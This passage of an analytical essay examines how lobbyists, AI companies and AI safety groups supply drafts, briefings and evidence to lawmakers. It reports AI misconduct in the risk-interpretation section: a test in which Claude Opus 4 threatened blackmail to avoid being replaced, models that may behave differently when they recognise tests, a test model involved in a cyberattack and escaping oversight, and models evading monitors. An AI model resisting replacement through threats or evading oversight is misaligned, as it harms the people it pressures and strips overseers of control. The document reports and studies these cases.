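Copying can also make laws worse. Route Fifty (2022) describes a study by Jansa and Robert Dorrell of state laws on bullying, youth vaping and organ donation, in which copied laws were about 12 per cent less successful than customised ones. States with few resources may both copy more and carry out their laws less well, so copying may not be the whole cause. But some errors come directly from the copied text. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake copied from an ALEC model.

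Legislators can rely heavily on outside drafts even when they are well staffed, as in California. A "sponsor" there can be an outside person or organisation that writes a bill and finds a legislator to introduce it. Mary Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) finds that 40 per cent of bills introduced from 1993 to 2014 listed such a sponsor, as did more than 60 per cent of those that became law. Legislators used fewer of these bills as they gained experience. More staff may therefore lead legislators to check and rewrite outside drafts rather than stop using them.

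More professional legislatures may have their own problems. Hertel-Fernandez cites the political scientist Lynda Powell, who argues that interest groups have more influence in them because a seat is worth more and campaigns cost more. Neutral drafters don't necessarily help either. The director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office told the newspapers that it often copied model legislation and left the legislator to decide whether to use it. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the legislature's lawyers a model bill from a conservative think tank and asked for it to be "drafted as stated".

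### In-house advice and disclosure

Technical advisers who work for the legislature could help with a different problem, the effort needed to check what lobbyists provide. In the example of the two reforms, the legislator would investigate the important one even after reading the group's study if it took her less than 15 points of effort. Her voters would then get back everything they had lost.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study technical questions and stopped funding it in 1995. A board with equal numbers from both parties oversaw its studies, which generally set out policy options without recommending one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does similar studies and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service also answers members' technical questions.

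The office's closure isn't a clean test of whether such advice reduces reliance on lobbyists, because the House also cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995. In Zelizer's experiments, briefings by legislative staff raised support for bills, which suggests that legislators would use the advice. But a neutral agency can't replace the speeches and vote counts that lobbyists supply to their own side. It also takes on a limited number of studies, so someone still has to decide which issues it should study.

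A cheaper reform would be to require disclosure of outside drafting. KQED reported that California's legislators named their bills' outside sponsors voluntarily. Neither house required them to reveal that a sponsor existed or had written the whole bill, and lobbyists' quarterly reports listed the bills they had worked on but not what they had done. Some sponsors chose to stay hidden because their names might have hurt the bill or its author. A mandatory rule would therefore reveal most about the groups that voluntary lists miss. If it required dated drafts, it would also help researchers work out whether a legislator or a group had the idea first.

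Disclosing who wrote a bill might not change many legislators' decisions. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had signed on to 72 bills that contained model text, after reading short memos that left out who had written the bills. When reporters sent him the list, he said he would reconsider his support for two. With disclosure, Hope's colleagues in Virginia would have known that their bills came from ALEC, but they would still have needed someone to work out what those bills would do to workers.

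## What AI companies and AI safety groups supply to lawmakers

Legislators who write AI bills need policy analysis, drafting, political intelligence and labour, just as other legislators do. AI companies offer some of this help, and so do AI safety groups, which are nonprofits that want binding rules because they consider advanced AI dangerous. The two sides overlap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lobbies for its own business and also gives money to a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules.

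### Company spending and staff

OpenAI and Anthropic had little presence in Washington until a few years ago. Both set records for their own lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The table compares them with Meta, using federal disclosures that Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, report in millions of dollars:

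| Company | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. This total is not comparable with the figures in the table, because it implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the press figures for that quarter add up to less than $5.2 million.

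Most of this money pays for people. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists who worked for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or OpenAI in the first quarter, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet, which owns Google, had 88 and Meta had 86. Thirty worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. The count overstates the work done on AI policy, because Meta's lobbyists also deal with privacy and children's safety online, and Microsoft's with tax and software patents.

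Outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This figure includes the whole fee from any report that mentions AI, even if the lobbyist also worked on other issues, but excludes spending on the companies' own staff. Lobbyists sell political intelligence to AI companies as well as giving it to legislators, and some of this advice never appears in the disclosures. The defence company TurbineOne, whose chief executive said it needed "expert guides" to Washington, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate to help with its AI messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees stay private.

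The lobbying disclosures list subjects and fees, so readers can't tell whether a lobbyist drafted an amendment for an ally or tried to persuade a sceptic.

### Companies that want different things

The lists of subjects show that AI companies have different priorities. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on defence procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use policies, all of which figured in its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied on export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips abroad. Axios found that in the second quarter Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls, with meetings in both chambers of Congress, the White House and two government departments.

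Other industries lobby against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, partly to protect its members' copyrights from companies that train models on music.

The clearest disagreement between AI companies was in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in spring 2026. Munis reports that OpenAI supported a bill that would exempt developers of the most advanced models from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would make developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The bill would also create a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people.

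A lobbyist for either company therefore can't sort legislators into friends and enemies of the AI industry. A state senator who sides with OpenAI on a liability bill may oppose it on copyright. This is consistent with subsidy theory, but each company has to find its allies issue by issue.

### Ten congressional aides in Austin

House ethics rules require detailed reports of trips that outside groups pay for, which give a rare view of whom an industry group chose to approach. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is a technology trade association, flew House aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of briefings and site visits. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen aides went, and it linked the trip to a bill that appeared soon afterwards.

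That bill was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large AI developers to undergo third-party safety audits twice a year and would bar states from enacting new AI regulations for three years. The trade association praised it. A policy counsel at the watchdog group Public Citizen said it stripped states of their authority to respond to real harms.

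The travel filings support part of the story. ITI Institute's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026) lists 12 aides who accepted, but notes that two of them did not attend. One of those two was the legislative director for Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI task force, although Shaw counts that aide among those who travelled. The legislative director for Ted Lieu, another co-chair, did go. The institute invited two of Obernolte's aides, but neither was on the final list, and it invited nobody from Trahan's office. Three of the ten who went were lawyers for the Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees AI, and they may have worked on the draft, but the filings don't record who wrote it.

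The group flew home on 28 May, a week before the draft came out. Three days of tours probably did not shape much of such a long text in the time left, but they could have affected how the aides judged it and what changes they later recommended.

The invitation list is better evidence about lobbying strategy than the guest list, because attendance also depended on who was free that week. The institute invited 77 aides from both parties, including 23 who worked for committees and at least 11 who worked for party leaders. Of the ten who went, six worked for committees and one for the majority whip. This pattern matches subsidy theory's prediction that lobbyists favour offices that can get the most done. It also matches the conjoint experiment in which lobbyists preferred members with influence over a proposal at its current stage, so it doesn't show whether the hosts hoped to help or to persuade.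 The institute said it invited the aides because of their work on technology policy.

The programme offered access and information rather than labour. At Google, all four speakers worked in public policy or government affairs. The aides also toured Dell, an Amazon warehouse, a Samsung chip factory and a university supercomputing centre, and heard about AI in sport at a minor-league baseball ground. A dinner at Cisco covered the security of AI systems. No session dealt mainly with the dangerous abilities of advanced models, and no speaker came from a safety or consumer group.

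The ITI Institute paid a modest $1,774.31 for one Energy and Commerce lawyer: $1,121.95 for transport, $422.90 for the hotel and $229.46 for meals. Spending this money on aides makes sense if, as Furnas's surveys suggest, staff members' own views determine which sources they trust. The experiment with California legislators, who responded to a lobbyist in a restaurant but not in their offices, suggests that the dinners may have mattered more than the briefings.

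### What each side offers as evidence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts how the AI industry might bring about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they cover instead of the public. Fifteen named agenda-setting and 13 named advocacy. Ten named academic capture, in which companies gain influence over the researchers who study them, and nine named control over information. The experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals.

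These numbers measure how many experts raised each concern, not how much influence each channel has. Their order is still relevant to subsidy theory, because a company can change a legislator's agenda with honest help alone, as in Cotton and Dellis's example of the two reforms.

A larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested the concern that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. The researchers collected public comments on 40 AI-related requests and proposals from ten federal agencies. They removed short comments and mass mailings, which left 2,664, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. Business comments contained less evidence than others of the same length, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators this way. Comments from universities, civil society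 groups and government bodies cited more research and more law.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through information. The conclusion is sound for comments, but narrower than it may seem. They removed reports attached to comments, so if a company submitted its own technical study as an appendix, that study would not be counted. They also counted safety groups with the rest of civil society. Comments are also public, and in Awad and Minaudier's model, a group with a useful ally does best by showing that ally its strong evidence privately. The public record may therefore leave out the most important material.

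Citing many sources doesn't make a commenter neutral. All types of commenter cited their own work, and a small group of organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations. The comments went to agencies, which must consider public submissions before issuing a rule. Legislators can ignore submissions, even those that cite many sources.

### Briefings and fellows

Safety groups have fewer lobbyists than the large companies, and some concentrate on teaching legislators about AI, which many have not studied. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, reported in 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties and that few of them were up to date on AI risks. ControlAI was describing its own work, and Parliament differs from Congress, but the example still fits poorly with subsidy theory. Under that theory, lobbyists mainly help their allies,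 whereas ControlAI spent months introducing itself to legislators who had no position.

Groups can also pay for staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, places people with technical training in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or more. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science also placed AI fellows in Senate offices, with support from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

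A fellow is the most literal kind of legislative subsidy, and may have a larger effect than the simple grant in Hall and Deardorff's model. Suppose an office spends ten hours a week on AI and receives a fellow who works 40. If those 40 hours were a simple grant, the office could spend most of them on other issues. If the fellow works only on AI, the office can move only its own aide's ten hours elsewhere, so the time it spends on AI rises from ten hours to at least 40, even if the legislator's priorities stay the same.

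Fellows work for the legislator, who may use them against their funders' wishes. But the funder has chosen what kind of expertise the office gets, and even an honest fellow may focus on the problems that he or she trained to notice. Politico reported in 2023 that critics feared fellows supported by Open Philanthropy would steer Congress towards speculative future dangers and away from present harms such as discrimination. The same objection applies to fellowships that companies finance.

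### California's SB 53

State laws on advanced AI show more of the drafting and bargaining than the federal disclosures do. California's law followed a failed bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and take precautions against them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research group, was one of its outside sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of academics to recommend an alternative.

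Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. Its sponsors were Economic Security Action California, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group. The early version protected employees who reported dangers and proposed a public computing cluster. After the academics published their report in June, Wiener added requirements for large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. Later amendments removed a plan for annual outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it at the end of the month.

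The sponsors helped an ally who had already fought for a stronger bill and lost. The academics supplied analysis that the governor had requested, which made it harder for him to dismiss. Anthropic's endorsement was useful to legislators in the middle because it came from a company that the law would regulate. Similarly, in Awad's model, the most persuasive intermediary is not the group's most reliable supporter.

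By September the bill called for disclosures that Anthropic already made voluntarily. Anthropic's support therefore showed that it could meet the requirements, but was weaker evidence of how much they would burden a developer that did not yet publish such material.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science and had worked in the technology industry, introduced New York's RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

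Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amend it in the next session. New York governors can negotiate such changes after a bill has passed. The agreement brought the act much closer to California's law, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Technology companies and investors had opposed the original version. Hochul may have responded to them, but she also had her own reason to prefer one standard in both states.

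In both states, the largest changes came late, under pressure from the governor. Subsidy theory is better at explaining how an ally's bill gets written and reaches the floor than what happens when someone with a veto wants a different bill. A safety group can give Wiener or Bores hundreds of hours of work and still lose the provision it cares about most.

### Election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and several technology executives and investors also gave over $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million over the year. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who want safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's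 *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that a second gift in July brought the total to $40 million.

The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, where Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Groups with ties to Anthropic supported him in an effort that Earle puts at $10 million. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. A single primary can't show whether the money decided the result, but other legislators thinking of sponsoring an AI bill will have noticed the race.

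Hall and Deardorff's model doesn't cover spending of this kind, because it takes the legislators and their aims as given. A super PAC can change who the legislators are. If it succeeds, the company's lobbyists will have more allies to help in the next Congress, and a researcher who began studying the lobbying then would see only friendly offices and useful briefings. Election spending can also discourage a legislator who keeps her seat. She may still believe in a strict AI law but choose to work on something that won't attract a $10 million campaign against her. In the model, this would look like a drop in the weight she gives the issue, which lobbying is assumed not to change.

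### The case against each side

Critics of the companies make two arguments that are easily confused. Campaign Legal Center argues that a few rich donors drown out everyone else, and cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Its proposed remedies concern campaign finance. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $40 million is a clear exception, though most of the money does seem to come from opponents of strict rules.

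The other argument is that AI companies influence regulation through ideas. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, maps how the industry interferes with regulation and how governments go along with it. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape. The study also found that former policymakers sometimes went on to work for the companies. Tran and colleagues cite related work by Yew and Judge, who show that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI firms. Public campaign finance would do little about that, because legislators who owe the industry nothing would still need someone to explain technical standards to them.

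The industry can reasonably reply that its engineers know how the systems work, and that a legislature that refused to hear them would write worse laws. Aides who have seen a chip factory can better judge a bill on export controls. In the Austin programme, the companies' participation was a smaller problem than the shortage of speakers with different interests.

Critics say that AI safety groups help large companies, whether or not they intend to. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big companies don't need to capture the rules because they originated them.

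Whether this charge is right depends on which companies a law covers. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million, so start-ups are exempt but a company just over the threshold is not. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of that company's revenue but only 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a competitor that earned $10 billion. The charge is therefore weak when made on behalf of small firms and stronger when made on behalf of mid-sized challengers. It also fits some companies better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois, which they would be unlikely to have done if regulation helped every leading developer equally.

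### How well subsidy theory fits

Subsidy theory predicts that both companies and safety groups will work mainly with allies. Safety groups' work on state legislation supports this. Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored SB 1047 and later SB 53, both with the same senator. The public evidence on companies is thinner. It shows that Anthropic supported SB 3261, a bill it agreed with, but not how much of the work it did for the bill's author.

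The prediction about productive offices holds up fairly well. It fits the committee lawyers in Austin and Wiener, who chaired the California Senate's budget committee when he carried SB 53. Bores is a partial exception. He was in his second term and led no major committee, but his training let him get more done in an hour of work on AI than most colleagues could. That also counts as productivity in the model, which makes the prediction harder to disprove.

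Subsidy theory also implies that groups without money or large memberships can gain access if they share a legislator's aims. In 2025, the sponsors of SB 53 helped write a law that applies to some of the richest companies in the world, although they had no super PAC to match the industry's. Since Anthropic began financing Public First in early 2026, a member of Congress who welcomes a safety group may want its analysis or campaign money from people who agree with it, and researchers will find it harder to tell which.

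The theory's account of uncommitted legislators may fit AI less well. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists not to lobby them except before some close votes. They had in mind issues such as clean air, on which most members had taken positions years earlier. Members have no long voting record on AI safety to show where they stand, and party is a poor substitute when a Republican and a Democrat write the main House draft together.

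In a variation on the earlier example, suppose a legislator will spend 50 of her 100 hours on AI safety once she has chosen a side, and there is a 60 per cent chance that she will side with the safety groups. Ten hours of general help from a group will add five units of progress if she supports its side and take away five if she opposes it. The average gain is one unit, compared with two from the weak ally, who gave the issue only 20 of her hours.

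Now suppose the group spends the same ten hours on briefings that raise the chance of her support to 70 per cent. Her 50 hours count for the group if she supports it and against it if she doesn't, so her expected contribution rises from 10 hours to 20. The group would gain only eight hours by giving its strongest ally ten hours of general help. Because the gain comes from work she will do later, the briefings don't have to take place near a vote.

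The result depends on how much a briefing can change a legislator's chance of support and how much she will care about the issue afterwards. A briefing that raised her chance of support by five percentage points, about the effect of the staff briefings in Zelizer's experiment, would be worth five units if she were going to spend 50 hours on the issue, but only two if she were going to spend 20. The lobbyist's briefings that Camp and colleagues studied had no detectable effect. But the veterans' bills in those experiments were less novel than AI, and a legislator who has never thought about an issue may be easier to persuade than one who has heard the arguments before.

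Persuasion should also become less useful as legislators settle on positions, and some already have. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. Lobbyists learn from each such episode which members are on their side. If subsidy theory is right, they should then spend less time introducing themselves to undecided members and more time drafting for their allies.

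## How companies and safety groups compete to interpret AI risk findings

A lobbyist who wants to win over an undecided legislator on AI safety usually has to explain what a risk finding means. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In trials where the emails described the replacement as a more capable model with the same values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair 84 per cent of the time.

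The blackmail percentage applies to one scenario, which the testers built so that Claude could only resort to blackmail or accept its replacement. A legislator who hears only the percentage may mistake it for the chance that Claude will blackmail its users. To judge the risk in ordinary use, she would also need to know how often similar situations arise and whether the model behaves the same way when they are real.

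Suppose such a situation arises once in 10 million conversations, and the model then behaves as it did in the test. A billion conversations would include 100 of these situations and 84 threats. A company could truthfully say that the model makes a threat in about one conversation in 12 million, while a safety group could truthfully say that 84 people would face blackmail. The test doesn't show whether the assumed rate of one in 10 million is close to correct.

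A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might behave better because someone is watching, or play along with an obviously invented plot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own assessment of its models, lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Scientists can dispute evidence in any field, as industry toxicologists did over soot in the clean air fight. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is at a very early stage. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. She adds that companies seldom make standardised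 claims that outsiders could check.

### Rival readings of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a test at OpenAI led to a cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes how the incident soon reached Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate. He asked 16 questions and called both the test and the company's reported failure to limit the damage "reckless".

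OpenAI was lobbying Congress for AI safety legislation at the same time. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI capabilities had entered a new stage that required a new stage of policy, and that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone. Safety and consumer groups, including Encode AI and Public Citizen, also pressed Senate leaders that month, citing the summer's incidents as proof that companies could not set their own safety rules.

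| | What they emphasised | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | OpenAI's conduct during and after the test | An investigation of the company |
| Safety and consumer groups | Models that escaped human oversight, and companies that were not fully open about it | Binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further |
| OpenAI | New capabilities that no single company can manage | National safety requirements, supportive state laws, standards led by the industry, and global standards |

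The incident affected another company, so nobody in this dispute could dismiss it as an artificial exercise, but the two sides could still disagree about its cause. If the main problem was the model, other developers' models may soon be as dangerous, and a rule for the whole industry makes sense. The case for investigating OpenAI is stronger if the main problem was how it ran the test. Both could have contributed, but the second explanation puts more blame on OpenAI.

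The incident also complicates proposals to check models before release, because the attack began during a test and a check just before release could have come too late to prevent it. The safety groups wanted models examined before internal use as well as before release. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Legislators could take this as evidence that companies respond to danger without a law, or as an admission by the companies that the danger is serious.

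### Demonstrations for legislators

Lobbyists can also show legislators what a model does. According to press accounts, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology told the first of the Senate's closed AI forums, in September 2023, that his staff had spent $800 removing the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that people could find such instructions online.

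Both men could have been right. Harris was talking about what the model could do, and Zuckerberg about whether it added anything to what a search engine already offered. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to compare people who use the model with people who use only a search engine. A demonstration in which the model explains all ten steps of a laboratory procedure would look equally alarming whether the model helped novices complete seven steps instead of six or nine instead of one.

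Legislators also give their own demonstrations. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice. This demonstration needed less interpretation because the senators could hear for themselves that the imitation was convincing.

There is little good evidence on whether demonstrations change what legislators do. The Senate forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence and left most regulation to the committees. There is no sign in the roadmap that Harris's warning prevailed, but the warning was only one exchange in a long series of meetings. The closest experimental evidence comes from the briefings on veterans' bills, where information from legislative staff seemed to increase support and information from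 a lobbyist did not.

A demonstration might work better than those briefings because a legislator doesn't have to take the lobbyist's word for what she saw. She still has to trust the lobbyist about how many attempts failed and how much help the model had. Researchers could give some offices a live demonstration and others a written account of the same result, then compare their questions at hearings and their work on bills over the following year. That comparison would reveal much more than asking legislators how worried they felt as they left the room.

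A demonstration persuades a legislator if it makes her care more about AI safety. A demonstration can also serve as a subsidy to an ally who already wants a bill, because she can use it at a hearing or show it to her colleagues without her staff having to prepare one.

### Evidence that only the company and its reviewers have seen

AI companies hold the models, the training records and most reports of what went wrong internally. A safety group can test a released model, but it needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased one. The government has widened this gap in access to information. LaCasse reports that in August the White House shared the outline of a voluntary AI security framework with a handful of technology companies without publishing the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details to be released, and a nonprofit went to court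 to obtain them.

Outside reviewers can narrow the gap if companies give them access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part, and METR noted where redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Later in the year, METR looked more closely at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, which included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic could veto or redact the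 review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

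A lobbyist for Anthropic could accurately tell a legislator that independent reviewers agreed with the company's assessment, and a safety group could accurately tell her that the same reviewers found the company's evidence inadequate. The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters most for legislation. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough harm, it may rise with the next model, but if it is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low for longer. A summary that gives only the reviewers' verdict would omit that reason.

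METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The legislator would again hear two accurate accounts, one about the level of risk and one about how close the models were to the warning threshold. She would also need to know which threshold applied, because Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research in that Risk Report.

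METR's greater access did not let the public see more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on the redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so a legislator who obtained the full documents would still need help interpreting them.

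Trade secrets also weaken an argument from the earlier models of persuasion. In Awad and Minaudier's example, withholding weak evidence did not help the group because the legislator assumed that anything missing was unfavourable. She can't assume this if the company also has an innocent reason to withhold good evidence. Suppose a company has 100 unpublished test results, half reassuring and half worrying. It withholds all 50 worrying results, and 20 of the reassuring ones to protect trade secrets. When the legislator sees that a result is missing, she should put the chance that it is worrying at 71 per cent (50 out of 70) instead of 100. A reviewer who has read the withheld result can tell her whether it is worrying, as long as the company can't veto the answer.

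*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Legislators will need to know who chose each auditor, what the auditor saw and who could edit the result, because two audits with the same conclusion could differ greatly in reliability.

### When allies want different rules

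Hall and Deardorff argue that a lobbyist has no reason to mislead a legislator who shares his aim. But an AI company and a legislator who both want to prevent a catastrophe may still want different rules, as the health group and the committee chair with a steelworks in her district did over ozone. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models how such a disagreement affects the honesty of advice. In their model, an adviser knows the facts and the decision-maker cannot check what he tells her.

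Suppose the danger from a new model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the company knows the figure. The legislator wants a rule whose strictness, on the same scale, equals the danger. The company also wants stricter rules for more dangerous models, but always 10 points looser than she does. If she believed any exact figure the company reported, it would report 50 when the danger was 60. She can foresee this, so she doesn't believe exact figures.

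The company can credibly tell her only whether the danger is above or below 70. She then sets the strictness at the middle of the range it reports, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". When the danger is exactly 70, the company wants a strictness of 60, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 35 when the danger is lower and 85 when it is higher, so it gains nothing by lying.

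The legislator therefore loses most of the detail, even though she and the company agree that dangerous models need stricter rules. When the danger is 69, she sets a rule about half as strict as she would want. The company could credibly distinguish five levels of danger if their preferences differed by only 2 points, but she could learn nothing from it if they differed by 25 or more.

A safety group that wants rules 10 points stricter than she does has the opposite problem, because it would overstate the danger. If the group also knows the facts, and each adviser says only whether the danger is above or below a single line, hearing both helps her:

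| Whom she hears | Ranges of danger she can tell apart | Strictness she sets | Average distance from the rule she would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 50 | 25 |
| The company | 0–70, 70–100 | 35, 85 | 14.5 |
| The safety group | 0–30, 30–100 | 15, 65 | 14.5 |
| Both | 0–20, 20–80, 80–100 | 10, 50, 90 | 11 |

The safety group often doesn't know the facts because the company controls the models. It can then offer a rival interpretation of published results but can say little about unpublished ones. Giving outside evaluators access to the models would help the legislator, because they could check the company's claims and give the safety group firmer evidence for its arguments.

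One such disagreement concerns a leaked draft bill by Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the bill as a variation on the Frontier Act, a federal proposal for regulating advanced AI, and judges it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He wants AI to be safe and credits Anthropic with taking bold stands, so they disagree about which law would make AI safe.

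Accepting such a draft would save a legislator's staff a great deal of work, so the draft is a subsidy. She would still need someone else to check it, because she would have to know which state laws it would cancel, and the company that wrote it may not be the best source of advice on whether those laws are worth keeping.

Legislators who want strong rules also disagree with each other. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills on the most advanced AI as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

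| Bill | Main sponsors | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing a model, with testing by independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations would test models, without binding federal safety standards |

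The same risk finding could support any of these bills. For instance, a report that a model had evaded its monitors might persuade Beyer that government testers should work inside the company and persuade Trahan that independent organisations should test the model. A lobbyist who wants one of the bills to pass has reason to stress the part of the report that best supports it.

### Who cites what

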